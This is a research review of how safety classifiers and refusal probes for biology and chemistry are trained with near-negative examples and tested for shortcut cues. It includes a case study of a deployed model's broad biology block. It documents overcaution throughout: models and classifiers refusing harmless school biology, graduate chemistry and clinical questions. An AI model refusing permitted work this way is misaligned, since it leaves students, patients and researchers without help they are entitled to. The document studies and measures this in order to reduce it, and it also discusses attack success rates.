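After ordinary safety training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B answered only 34% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. Adding the 250 XSTest prompts to the training data as normal examples raised this to 53%, and using them in the contrastive stage raised it to 71%. The share of harmful prompts handled safely hardly changed, at 95%, 95% and 94%. How a developer uses near negatives can therefore affect how much they help. The answers did get slightly worse, with a language model judge preferring them to the ordinarily trained model's answers 45.8% of the time.

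A developer could add this stage when fine-tuning a separate refusal classifier. It is less convenient for a probe, because it changes the activations the probe reads, which means changing the guarded model itself.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured a prompt's hardness by the share of the model's answers to it that were harmful. They generated 64 answers to each of 5,000 prompts designed to get past safeguards and had three safety classifiers vote on whether each answer was harmful. They then trained the model on the hardest prompts, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers.

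A second version alternated these prompts with an equal number of harmless ones written in the same style as the attacks. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on WildJailbreak, which contains both kinds of prompt, and on a set of ordinary harmless prompts.

| Training | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
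| Hardest harmful prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest harmful prompts and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random harmful prompts and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The lookalikes undid much of the damage, but the model still refused about half of them in the third row. Choosing harmful prompts at random instead of taking the hardest let more attacks through but caused fewer wrongful refusals of lookalikes. Training on only the hardest harmful prompts may therefore make a classifier too likely to refuse anything that resembles them.

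Gupta and colleagues argue that ordinary harmless prompts would not have fixed the problem, because the model mostly made mistakes on prompts that look like attacks. This is plausible, but they have not tested it, because they did not train a version that mixed the hard prompts with ordinary harmless ones.

**FakeHarm.** López-Ávila and colleagues wanted a model to refuse political manipulation and still answer factual questions about politics. Training only on harmful political prompts raised the refusal rate from 9.47% to 84.75% on such prompts, but also from 2% to 74% on XSTest's safe prompts.

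FakeHarm, one of their remedies, is a set of harmless prompts that contain dangerous-looking words or topics. They generated 12,175 prompts of 18 types, such as figures of speech, historical events and professional uses of sensitive terms. They removed 157 that a safety classifier labeled harmful and another 63 for which the model they were training did not give a verified answer, which left 11,955. The types are very uneven in size, with 3,302 prompts for words with two meanings and only 108 for definitions. A biology version would probably need the opposite balance, since students often ask for definitions.

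Adding FakeHarm sharply reduced refusals on XSTest. Its effect on safety is unclear, because López-Ávila and colleagues report in one place that it lowered the rate of harmful answers and in another that FakeHarm raised that rate.

They also tested about 5,000 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful political ones. On 1,539 new pairs, these cut refusals of the harmless prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%. In a later comparison with a different training mixture, those refusals fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, but refusals on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. Counterparts seem to correct mistakes near the boundary they cover but do little about refusals triggered by alarming words elsewhere, which is a good reason to keep the two kinds of negative example in separate tiers.

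Of these methods, counterparts look the most promising for biology because they target the boundary between hazardous and harmless requests on the same topic. But as with Xue and colleagues' matched examples, the improvement could be much smaller in biology.

### What near negatives can do to recall

Suppose a classifier cannot distinguish 20 hazardous requests in its training set from 20 harmless ones. If it learns to predict the labels as accurately as it can, it gives all 40 a score of 0.5, the share that are hazardous. With a threshold of 0.4, it refuses them all. Adding 60 more harmless requests of the same kind lowers the score to 20/100, or 0.2, so it allows all 100. Its recall on the hazardous requests falls from 100% to zero, and it is no better at recognising danger.

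The political pairs suggest that extra near negatives do much less harm if the classifier can learn to tell them from harmful prompts. In the first comparison, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 91.88% to 87.72% when López-Ávila and colleagues added the counterparts. This loss is small beside the drop in wrongful refusals, but the model missed about 50% more harmful prompts than before. That might be acceptable for political persuasion but not for biological weapons. Gupta and colleagues' lookalikes had a similar drawback, more than doubling the share of attacks that succeeded.

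Mislabelled near negatives reduce recall even when the classifier could have recognised the danger. If 10 of 40 hazardous requests of one kind are wrongly labelled as negatives, the classifier learns that such requests are positive 75% of the time and scores them at about 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, it misses all 40, including the 30 that were labelled correctly.

*ARHN* describes the same conflict in search systems, where mislabelled negatives push a relevant document away from the other relevant ones during training. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* reports a 10% to 15% loss of performance in difficult fields and says the remedies recovered most or all of it. These figures come from search, so the loss in a refusal classifier could be larger or smaller.

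One remedy is to train with slightly less certain labels, such as 0.05 instead of 0 for a negative, to limit the influence of any single mistake. This helps with scattered errors, but not when specialists have misjudged a whole group of requests. To catch those errors, a developer can measure recall for each hazard category after adding each batch of near negatives. If recall drops sharply in one category and stays level in the others, the new negatives on that topic are the first labels to check.

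## Benign examples written from a policy, and what they changed in deployed classifiers

Benchmarks contain only the harmless questions that people wrote for other purposes. A developer can instead write down what the classifier should allow and have a language model produce the examples. Anthropic trains the classifiers that guard Claude this way and has published the rules for one that detects requests about chemical weapons. Ordinary and dangerous work overlap in chemistry much as they do in biology.

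### From a written rule to a training example

Sharma and colleagues call their set of rules a constitution. One list describes restricted content, such as how to acquire or produce the most tightly controlled chemicals. The other describes permitted content, in three groups:

| Permitted content | Examples from the published rules | False rule it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | High-school laboratory procedures, baking, photosynthesis | Refuse chemistry |
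| Harmless requests outside chemistry | Gardening advice, a film review, making a sandwich | Refuse anything unfamiliar |
| Harmful requests outside chemistry | Creating a fake ID, running a Ponzi scheme | Refuse anything that sounds criminal |

The last group includes requests for fake IDs, which are negatives in the training data because this classifier is only meant to detect chemical weapons. Claude should not help anyone make a fake ID, but other safeguards have to handle those requests.

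Some of the permitted rules use the same words as the restricted ones. The restricted list mentions purifying and concentrating chemicals, while the permitted list includes purifying natural gas and increasing one's concentration at work. Sharma and colleagues don't explain these entries, but examples based on them should make the classifier less likely to treat a word like "purification" as a sign of danger.

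A "helpful-only" model turns a rule into training data by writing requests that fit it. For the rule that permits explaining high-school chemistry, these might include a question about why a titration needs an indicator. The model also writes answers, which are used to train the output classifier. A language model then filters out accidental refusals, because any left among the harmful answers could teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

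Next, Sharma and colleagues vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions that precede them and putting them into formats that attackers use. In their prototype, at least, they did this to both positives and negatives. If they varied only the positives, the classifier might flag a harmless question in Portuguese because of its language.

Finally, they add a pool of harmless requests and answers from outside contractors, not from Claude's users. The pool can cover ordinary requests that nobody thought to write a rule for.

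The same model writes the harmful and the harmless examples, so the two sets don't differ in which model wrote them. That difference may have misled Chen and colleagues, whose two sets of answers came from different versions of Claude. The pool doesn't have the advantage of a shared model, because all of its examples are negatives.

The choice of which model to fine-tune also affects how well the classifier works. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training in how to behave as an assistant. Models already trained to refuse harmful requests gave worse results. They suspect that such a model still applies the definition of harm it learned earlier. For example, it may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution restricts only chemical weapons. A developer who starts from an assistant that already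 refuses too many biology questions may therefore need more near negatives to correct this.

One of their findings seems to count against near negatives. They also used a language model to generate attacks for training, along with supposedly benign requests. They left this data out of the chemical-weapons classifiers because the benign requests were so similar to the restricted categories that they added noise to the training data. They advise other developers to check that benign requests do not come too close to the boundary.

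The problem is probably unreliable labels more than closeness to the boundary. When a model writes a request near the boundary and no specialist reads it, nobody knows which side it belongs on. The advice makes sense for data that a developer generates in bulk, but a near negative that a specialist has approved doesn't carry the same risk.

### Training without the permitted rules

To measure what the permitted rules contribute, Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from those rules and kept the contractors' pool unchanged. Including the examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, which could be percentage points or a relative gain.

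Sharma and colleagues explain that harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks by allowing a lower threshold for blocking requests. They set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly blocks only a small share of harmless requests. Suppose a classifier trained without the rules describing permitted content gives many ordinary chemistry questions a score of 0.8. The threshold then has to be above 0.8, so the classifier misses a hazardous request that scores 0.7. If training on permitted chemistry lowers the scores of the ordinary questions to 0.3, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.5 and catch the hazardous request, provided that it still scores above 0.5.

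This may also be why the result looks so different from those of Gupta and colleagues and López-Ávila and colleagues, who found that training on harmless lookalikes reduced safety somewhat. They trained language models to refuse, and such models have no threshold to adjust afterwards. A developer with a separate classifier can use the improvement to reduce wrongful refusals, raise recall, or do some of both.

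The experiment removed all three groups of permitted content at once, so it doesn't show whether the near negatives mattered more than the distant ones. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed one group at a time. Removing the harmless chemistry examples, which are this classifier's near negatives, is the closest published counterpart to the missing biology experiment. Performance clearly fell whichever group they left out, especially for the output classifier, but no single group mattered most for both classifiers. This supports collecting negatives in several tiers rather than relying on near negatives alone.

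In both experiments, removing examples also made the training set smaller, and Sharma and colleagues don't mention replacing them with others. They found in a separate test that more training data improves robustness, so some of the loss may come from having less data rather than from lacking a particular kind.

In the first experiment, when the permitted rules were left out, the input classifier's harmless requests came from the contractors' pool, while a language model had written the harmful ones. The classifier may therefore also have learned to tell them apart partly by writing style. If so, part of the gain from the permitted rules came from giving both classes the same style, which is still a good reason to generate negatives in the same way as positives.

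Sharma and colleagues also refined the rules over time by finding harmless topics that a classifier tended to refuse, adding them to the permitted rules and retraining the classifier. They report that this reduced false positives in preliminary tests, but give no numbers. The method is hard-negative mining applied to topics. Compared with adding the blocked requests themselves, it takes less specialist work, because a specialist approves one new rule instead of labelling every request. The new rule can also be used to generate examples that no user has sent yet.

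### How often these classifiers refused harmless requests

The first prototype was far too strict to deploy. It covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version refused about 1.74%. By then, Sharma and colleagues had greatly expanded the rules describing permitted content, but they had also changed the thresholds and used more training data, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the rules.

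The classifiers that detected only chemical weapons did better still. They raised refusals on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points. On harmless chemistry, the results depended heavily on the type of question:

| Requests | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself |
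| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The classifiers handled school and college chemistry well but blocked about a quarter of the graduate-level questions, possibly because the published rules include few graduate-level topics. The rules permit about 40 kinds of harmless chemistry, most of them about households, industry or school. Chromatography and nanomaterials are among the few that are typical of graduate study. In the three-feature example, benign questions from school biology left the same gap.

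Sharma and colleagues instead attribute these mistakes to the classifiers not being capable enough to judge complex technical text. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness. Both explanations could be right. Retraining the same classifier with rules for graduate-level chemistry would help show how much each one matters, but Sharma and colleagues don't report such a test.

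*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, which uses a probe that takes little compute to decide which exchanges a larger classifier should check. During a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), reports this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%.

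That comparison exaggerates the improvement. The original figure came from a chemical weapons classifier protecting an older model, whereas the new system covers all four kinds of weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports that its own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system's rate is about a third lower than that. The new system also used synthetic data from a similar pipeline, so better harmless examples are not the obvious explanation for the drop.

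Probes still handled science poorly. When the researchers set a probe and two separate classifiers to refuse the same share of ordinary chats, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. They suggest that future work generate examples aimed at the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and Anthropic's summary repeats the suggestion. By January 2026, then, the company considered targeted negative examples a promising way to reduce false positives. Later that year it had a strong reason to rewrite the harmless examples for a biology classifier.

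### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June as the public version of a more restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards automatically rerouted certain requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a less capable model, a process Anthropic calls a fallback.

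Anthropic had two reasons to be cautious. It thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, according to the models' system card, a report on their abilities and risks. The technology site Silicon Canals reported from the launch announcement that Anthropic also no longer believed blocking only requests close to weapons was enough for a model this scientifically capable.

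*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned test from June, sent Fable 5 the first 15 test questions from each of eight MMLU subjects. The system blocked all 15 school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 of the questions on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions.

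These numbers describe one configuration at one point in time, as the test's author warns, and 15 questions per subject is very few. The author emphasizes that school biology was blocked more often than virology, but that difference could be chance. If the system treated the two subjects alike, all four of the answered questions would still fall in the same subject about one time in ten. The difference between biology and the three unrelated subjects, however, is much too large to be chance.

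Better-documented tests suggest the same thing. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a results page from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reports many refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, puts Vals AI's refusal rate on those subjects at nearly 100%. It also reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. These tests cover broader sets of science questions than the unsigned one, but they don't separate school biology from virology.

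The write-up of the June test describes the blocks as a "mis-fire", but Anthropic later said it had blocked almost all biology on purpose. Under such a policy, a classifier that refuses a question about giraffes is working as intended. The test results are good evidence of what users experienced, but they can't show that poor negative examples taught the classifier the wrong rule.

Some blocks are harder to explain by policy. Silicon Canals reported that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, was blocked in new sessions after typing only "Hello". According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and stored memories, so epidemiology material in the researcher's context may have triggered the block. A training set of only single questions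 would not include such cases, so some negatives should combine a harmless request with biology files in the background.

Soon after the launch, Anthropic withdrew the model because of a US export-control directive. It had restored access by 7 August, when it announced a new biology classifier. It had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

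Fable 5 could now help more people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could give clinicians more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, so it continues to block some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dual-use ones.

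Anthropic changed the policy and the training data together, so the 85% figure doesn't show how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. A narrower policy would have reduced fallbacks even if the classifier were no more accurate. The announcement says the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't report how often the classifier misses hazardous requests.

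That missing number matters because the announcement could report the same 85% reduction whether or not the updated classifier still caught every dual-use request. Suppose 1,000 biology requests caused fallbacks before the update, 950 of them harmless and 50 dual-use. After an 85% reduction, 150 remain. Those could be 100 harmless requests and all 50 dual-use ones, or 125 harmless and only 25 dual-use. In the second case, the updated classifier would miss half the dual-use requests that the old one caught.

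According to Anthropic's help page, biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, though the page again doesn't give the rates. The company is confident enough to charge for biology requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, so a student may pay for a harmless question that is blocked. It doesn't charge for such blocks in some other categories.

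LatchBio, a biology software company, tested the next model, Fable 5.1, when it was released on 1 September. Across 10,552 runs, the model refused nearly all tasks on biosecurity and on developing treatments, and on one set it answered only 7 of 100. It almost always refused work on pathogens, as the policy intends. It also refused to interpret how human genetic variants affect a patient's response to drugs, but it never refused a task about model organisms such as zebrafish or mice.

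A policy might well treat human genetics more strictly than zebrafish genetics, but no biology policy would explain why the refusal rate also depended on the software used to run the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in one program and 16.8% in another. Many of the refusals outside biosecurity came only after the model had started its analysis, and 40% of those runs had opened a common type of file for gene-expression data. These were professional research tasks, so the results are weak evidence of whether students and patients noticed the improvement Anthropic reported.

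### Whether to launch with a broad block

Anthropic justifies the broad block at launch by arguing that it let everyone outside biology use Fable 5 while work on the classifier continued. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. As evidence of catastrophic risk, the company cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, which a capable model could speed up.

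The fallback also reduces the harm of a mistake, because someone who asks about cell division is much better off with an answer from a weaker model than with no answer. But developers who call the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

An anonymous biologist disagrees in a guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (2026), saying that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence that its models are competent at biology. The biologist worries more about the precedent. If regulators required every new model to have Fable 5's original safeguards, the post argues, people could no longer ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. Heavy regulation could also slow the laboratory research that leads to new treatments.

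The disagreement depends largely on two quantities that outsiders can't check: how much the model would help an attacker, and how many more hazardous requests the broad classifier caught than a narrower one would have. If it caught hardly any more, biologists and patients lost two months of access for very little benefit. The August update makes the number of extra requests caught a more pressing question, because Anthropic decided it could remove most of the fallbacks and still block what it meant to block.

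A broad block is easier to justify when it is temporary, the company announces it, and blocked users still get some answer. Anthropic's block was temporary for students and patients, but professional researchers were still waiting in September. Anthropic took several weeks to describe harmless biology in detail. A developer planning a similar launch could at least write the rules for what is permitted beforehand, rather than waiting for users to complain.

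### Choosing between benchmarks and rules

A developer who needs negatives for a biology classifier can get them from benchmarks, from written rules or from both.

| | Benchmark negatives | Negatives written from a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little for existing questions, a lot for new expert ones | Mostly expert time spent on the rules |
| Coverage | Whatever the benchmark's writers included | Every topic that has a rule |
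| Realism | Exam questions, usually with answer options | Many formats, but in a language model's style |
| Control | Labels depend on the benchmark's purpose | Labels follow the developer's own rule |

The strongest argument for written rules is that they give a developer control over the training data. When Anthropic decided to allow more clinical questions, it could change the constitution and generate new data. A developer who relied on MMLU would have had to search for questions that matched the new policy or pay specialists to write them.

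The same control makes mistakes more damaging, because a badly worded rule can mislabel hundreds of examples, while a wrong label on a benchmark question affects only one. If a rule permits "general laboratory safety" and the model that writes the examples interprets it too loosely, some of the negatives might include details that the developer wanted to restrict, and they would all teach the classifier the same error. Specialists should therefore read a sample of the examples from every rule, and a larger sample where the rule comes close to restricted content.

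Rules are also limited by what their writers know about the field. A biosecurity expert may write excellent rules about pathogens but forget that patients ask about inherited metabolic disease. An easy way to find such gaps is to ask doctors, teachers and laboratory technicians what questions they would want to ask.

Even with written rules, a model may generate student questions that are tidier than the ones students type. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. Where privacy rules out real conversations, contractors can supply some of the missing variety, as they did for Sharma and colleagues.

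It makes sense for most developers to train mainly on examples written from rules and keep the benchmarks for testing. Sharma and colleagues tested on GPQA chemistry questions, which were written by people who had never seen the constitution, and found a weakness that a test built from the same rules might have missed.

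## Finding out which cues the trained classifier relies on

A false-positive rate measures how often a classifier wrongly refuses, but doesn't explain why. Sharma and colleagues learned from their GPQA test that their classifiers blocked too many graduate-level chemistry questions. The test couldn't show whether the classifiers were reacting to technical vocabulary, long questions or GPQA's writing style. Each cause requires different training examples, so a developer needs tests that change one cue at a time.

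### How a classifier can learn the benchmark

If every positive comes from WMDP and every negative from MMLU, a classifier can get every label right by recognising which benchmark a question came from. Adding MMLU's biology and virology questions to the negatives makes "refuse biology" a less accurate rule, but the classifier can still tell the benchmarks apart because those questions also come from MMLU.

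| Cue | How it could reveal the benchmark | Test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| House style | Each team of authors has favourite phrases | Word-count baseline |
| Length | One benchmark's questions may run longer | Length-only baseline |
| Answer options | Authors have habits when they invent wrong answers | Rewriting without options |
| Named organisms | WMDP-Bio is largely about pathogens, and most of MMLU is not | Organism swap |
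| Difficulty | WMDP-Bio is expert material, and much of MMLU is not | Comparison across academic levels |

The answer options are especially suspect, since O'Brien and colleagues found that language models could often pick the right WMDP-Bio answer from the options alone.

*When Benchmarks Lie* measures how much this kind of cue can inflate a score. Its classifiers learned to detect malicious prompts using 17 collections of prompts, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe on one Llama model had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test data both included prompts from every collection. The AUC was 0.912 when each collection in turn was left out of training and used for testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165.

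Accuracy also fell, by an average of 12.5 points, on five collections that contained both malicious and harmless prompts. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes did not close the gap. A training set made of WMDP and MMLU is a more extreme case, because it has only two sources and each has a single label.

### Word counts as a baseline

The easiest test is to train a simple classifier on the same data and see how well it does. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a good method, which turns each prompt into a list of word counts, scaled down for words that occur in most prompts, and fits a logistic regression, which learns one weight per word. Other versions use pairs of adjacent words, strings of three to five characters, or only the prompt's length. The version that performs best is the baseline a probe has to beat.

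If the baseline does nearly as well as the real classifier, most of the labels can be predicted from the words alone. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, describes such a case. On data like its training data, the fine-tuned language model scored 0.911 and a word-and-character baseline scored 0.868. On a separate dataset, their scores fell to 0.496 and 0.462. The language model had learned little beyond what the baseline captured that also applied to new text.

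As with Wang and colleagues' probes, a high baseline score doesn't prove that the trained classifier uses the same words, but the baseline's largest weights suggest which cues to test for. For example, a large weight on "virus" suggests the subject as a cue, and one on "which of the following" suggests a house style.

A low baseline score is more reassuring. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation data, so the probe must have used something other than word statistics. It could still have relied on a shortcut that word counts capture poorly, such as tone.

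Developers should run the baseline again after adding near negatives, because writing harmless counterparts can introduce new telltale words. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) had Claude write about half a million pairs, each made up of a harmful request and a harmless version that kept as many of its words as possible. They kept a running count of words that appeared on only one side and had later pairs use those words on the other side. Even so, 13,896 more pairs had "never" only in the harmful version than only in the harmless one. "Own" had the opposite imbalance, by 14,815 pairs. Editing the pairs afterwards roughly halved both imbalances.

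Harmless counterparts can also follow the same pattern. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, each one takes the perspective of a scholar or defender and ends with a statement that the content must not give operational detail. If that statement is kept in the finished training prompts, a classifier could learn to recognise it instead of judging the request.

### Rewriting questions in another format

Word counts describe the data but don't test the classifier. To test it, the developer rewrites questions whose labels are settled, changing their form but not what they ask, and compares the classifier's scores for the two versions.

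Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used this test on probes meant to detect whether a model is being evaluated or helping a user. The evaluation examples came from MMLU and two other benchmarks, and the others were chat messages of similar length. The probe classified nearly all the original examples correctly. After a language model rewrote the chat messages as benchmark questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, which shows that the probe relied on the layout.

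Training on both formats in both classes reduced the error on the rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. The result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the second probe had trained on prompts from the same four sources, so it might do worse on a new format. But it is encouraging for anyone building a refusal classifier, because changing the training data reduced the error without making the probe more complex.

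For a classifier trained on WMDP and MMLU, two rewrites are useful:

- **Harmless MMLU biology questions in the style of WMDP.** If their scores jump, the classifier has learned WMDP's house style. If they stay low, style is probably not an important cue.
- **WMDP-Bio questions as ordinary messages without answer options.** If their scores fall, recall on the benchmark overstates recall on real requests. As with rewritten training examples, a specialist has to check that the questions are still hazardous.

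Careless rewriting can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. Some of Devbunova's first rewrites accidentally included answers, and the probe classified only 55–70% of them as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%.

### Swapping the organism

The swap test checks whether a classifier refuses because of an alarming name, such as "chlorine gas" in an example from *HaloGuard 1.0*.

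In biology, the developer writes a harmless request about a familiar organism, then replaces the organism with a dangerous one. The request must stay harmless after the swap. "Who first described baker's yeast?" works because the same question about the plague bacterium is also harmless. A question about how to grow the organism would not work, because the answer might be restricted for the plague bacterium but not for yeast.

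The change in score is easier to interpret when the developer can compare it with the change that a real hazard causes. Suppose specialists write 200 sets of three requests: a harmless request about a familiar organism, the same request about a dangerous organism, and a hazardous request about that second organism. Two classifiers each score every request and refuse any they score above 0.5. The numbers in this table are invented.

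| Invented results | Harmless, familiar organism | Harmless, dangerous organism | Hazardous, dangerous organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, average score | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Classifier A, refused out of 200 | 4 | 112 | 148 |
| Classifier B, average score | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Classifier B, refused out of 200 | 3 | 11 | 141 |

Classifier A's average score rises by 0.53 from the first kind of request to the third, and 0.44 of that rise (83%) comes from the name alone. For Classifier B, the name accounts for 0.08 of a 0.51 rise, or 16%. A catches slightly more hazardous requests than B, 74% against 70.5%, so a developer who measured only recall would choose A. But A also refuses 56% of the harmless questions about dangerous organisms, and raising its threshold would help little because its average scores for the second and third kinds of request are close. A's training set needs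 more near negatives that name dangerous organisms.

The test is more convincing with a control that swaps one harmless organism for another. If replacing yeast with fruit flies changes the scores as much as replacing yeast with plague, the classifier is sensitive to small changes in general, and the alarming name may not be the cause.

### Leaving out a subject

A developer who has held out a subject, as in the worked training set with genetics, can compare the results on that subject with the results on familiar ones:

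| Result on the held-out subject | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Recall falls | The classifier recognises particular hazardous topics |
| Wrongful refusals rise | It needs harmless examples from each subject |
| Neither changes | It has learned hazard, or a cue that all subjects share |

The last row shows why this test cannot replace rewriting. Viral vector questions from WMDP-Bio still look like WMDP questions, so a classifier that recognises the benchmark would pass easily even if it had never seen a question about viral vectors. Leaving out an entire collection would expose such a classifier, but a developer whose positives all come from WMDP would have none left to train on. The best substitute is a small set of hazardous requests written by specialists who have not studied WMDP.

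With several sources, a developer can also check which features of a linear probe are reliable. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight after leaving out one collection:

retention = the lowest value of (weight with one collection left out / weight with all collections)

The features in this analysis came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one collection is missing has a retention of 0.125, so its usefulness depended mostly on that collection. Negative retention is worse, because the feature then counts as evidence for the opposite label. Across the models, between 28% and 44% of the most heavily weighted features were shortcuts of this kind.

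### Comparing academic levels

To test whether a classifier scores harmless questions as more dangerous when they require more expertise, the developer compares its average scores on harmless biology questions at each level: school and college questions from MMLU, graduate questions from GPQA, and research questions from specialists. The developer repeats the comparison with physics questions as a control.

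If the scores don't change with level, level is not an important cue. If they rise with level in both subjects, this suggests that the classifier gives higher scores to difficult text of any kind, and adding harmless expert questions from many fields to the negative examples should help. If they rise only in biology, the classifier has probably learned to refuse advanced biology, like the three-feature classifier with only school biology among its near negatives. It then needs harmless expert biology among its negative examples.

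A question's level of expertise is hard to separate from its vocabulary and length, because expert questions tend to be longer and more technical. A developer can test for this by rewriting the expert questions in plain language. If the scores drop sharply although the questions ask for the same information, the classifier was relying on technical wording. Hazardous questions need to be rewritten too, because a classifier that relies on technical wording also has lower recall, missing hazardous questions that are plainly worded.

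### BioRefusalAudit and the "biology detector"

The tests so far involve changing the request and observing the score. In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) also looked inside the models, using sparse autoencoders to compare a model's behavior with its active internal features. DeLeeuw built the project in a weekend at a hackathon in April 2026 and published the paper in May. It uses 75 prompts: 23 on benign biology, 30 on dual-use biology and 22 that DeLeeuw calls hazard-adjacent.

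*BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer* (2026), the project's results page, reports how strongly interventions on refusal-related features affected Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The effect was strong enough to meet the page's definition of a "named circuit" for 87% of the benign prompts but only 73% of the hazard-adjacent ones. The largest effect was on a harmless prompt about taxonomic classification, which the model answered anyway. The page concludes that the circuit is "a biology detector, not a hazard detector".

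The data are too thin to establish this result, which would be direct evidence that a model's refusal mechanism had learned the subject instead of the danger. The two percentages correspond to 20 of 23 prompts and 16 of 22. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time. All 75 prompts were about biology, so a feature that responds to almost any text would give similar results. To show that a feature detects biology, DeLeeuw would also have needed prompts about history or physics.

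The features are uncertain too. DeLeeuw selected them statistically, without checking their meaning, and acknowledges that many of the top ones encode general technical or governance vocabulary. Gemma 2 also didn't refuse any of the 75 prompts, which makes it an odd model for studying refusal.

In a follow-up with 100 prompts in each group, refusal features were active during nearly every answer the model gave. The model answered 84 benign prompts, 76 dual-use prompts and 33 hazard-adjacent prompts, and the features were active during 82, 76 and 33 of those answers. This is a reason to doubt that the features signal refusal. The count was lower for hazard-adjacent prompts because the model answered fewer of them, so the difference is little evidence about whether the features respond more to benign biology.

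DeLeeuw's simpler comparison of refusal rates is more informative. Llama 3.2 1B refused 30% of benign prompts and 91% of hazard-adjacent ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 83% and 95%, and Phi-3-mini refused 87% and 95%, so both barely distinguished the groups. All three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. The hazard-adjacent prompts were mild enough for a university lecture, so refusing them was not necessarily correct.

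### What a model's refusal signal represents

A probe reads a language model's activations, so its developer would like to know whether they contain a signal for harm separate from the model's tendency to refuse. Researchers often represent such a signal as a direction, which they find by averaging the activations for each of two groups of prompts and taking the difference. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harm and refusal have different directions.

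Researchers tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and read the activations at two points. Prompts grouped mainly by whether they were harmful at the end of the user's request, and mainly by whether the model would refuse at the end of the whole input, after the markers that the chat format adds. Harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused were on the harmless side at the first point and on the refusal side at the second, so the models seem to have represented these requests as harmless and refused them anyway.

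Zhao and colleagues then pushed the model's activations along each direction while asking it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. Pushing along the harmfulness direction made it answer "Certainly" about harmless requests. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", which they take as evidence that refusal does not change the model's judgement of harm. This second result is weaker than the first because "No" is also a word of refusal, so the push may have made that answer more likely even if the model's judgement changed.

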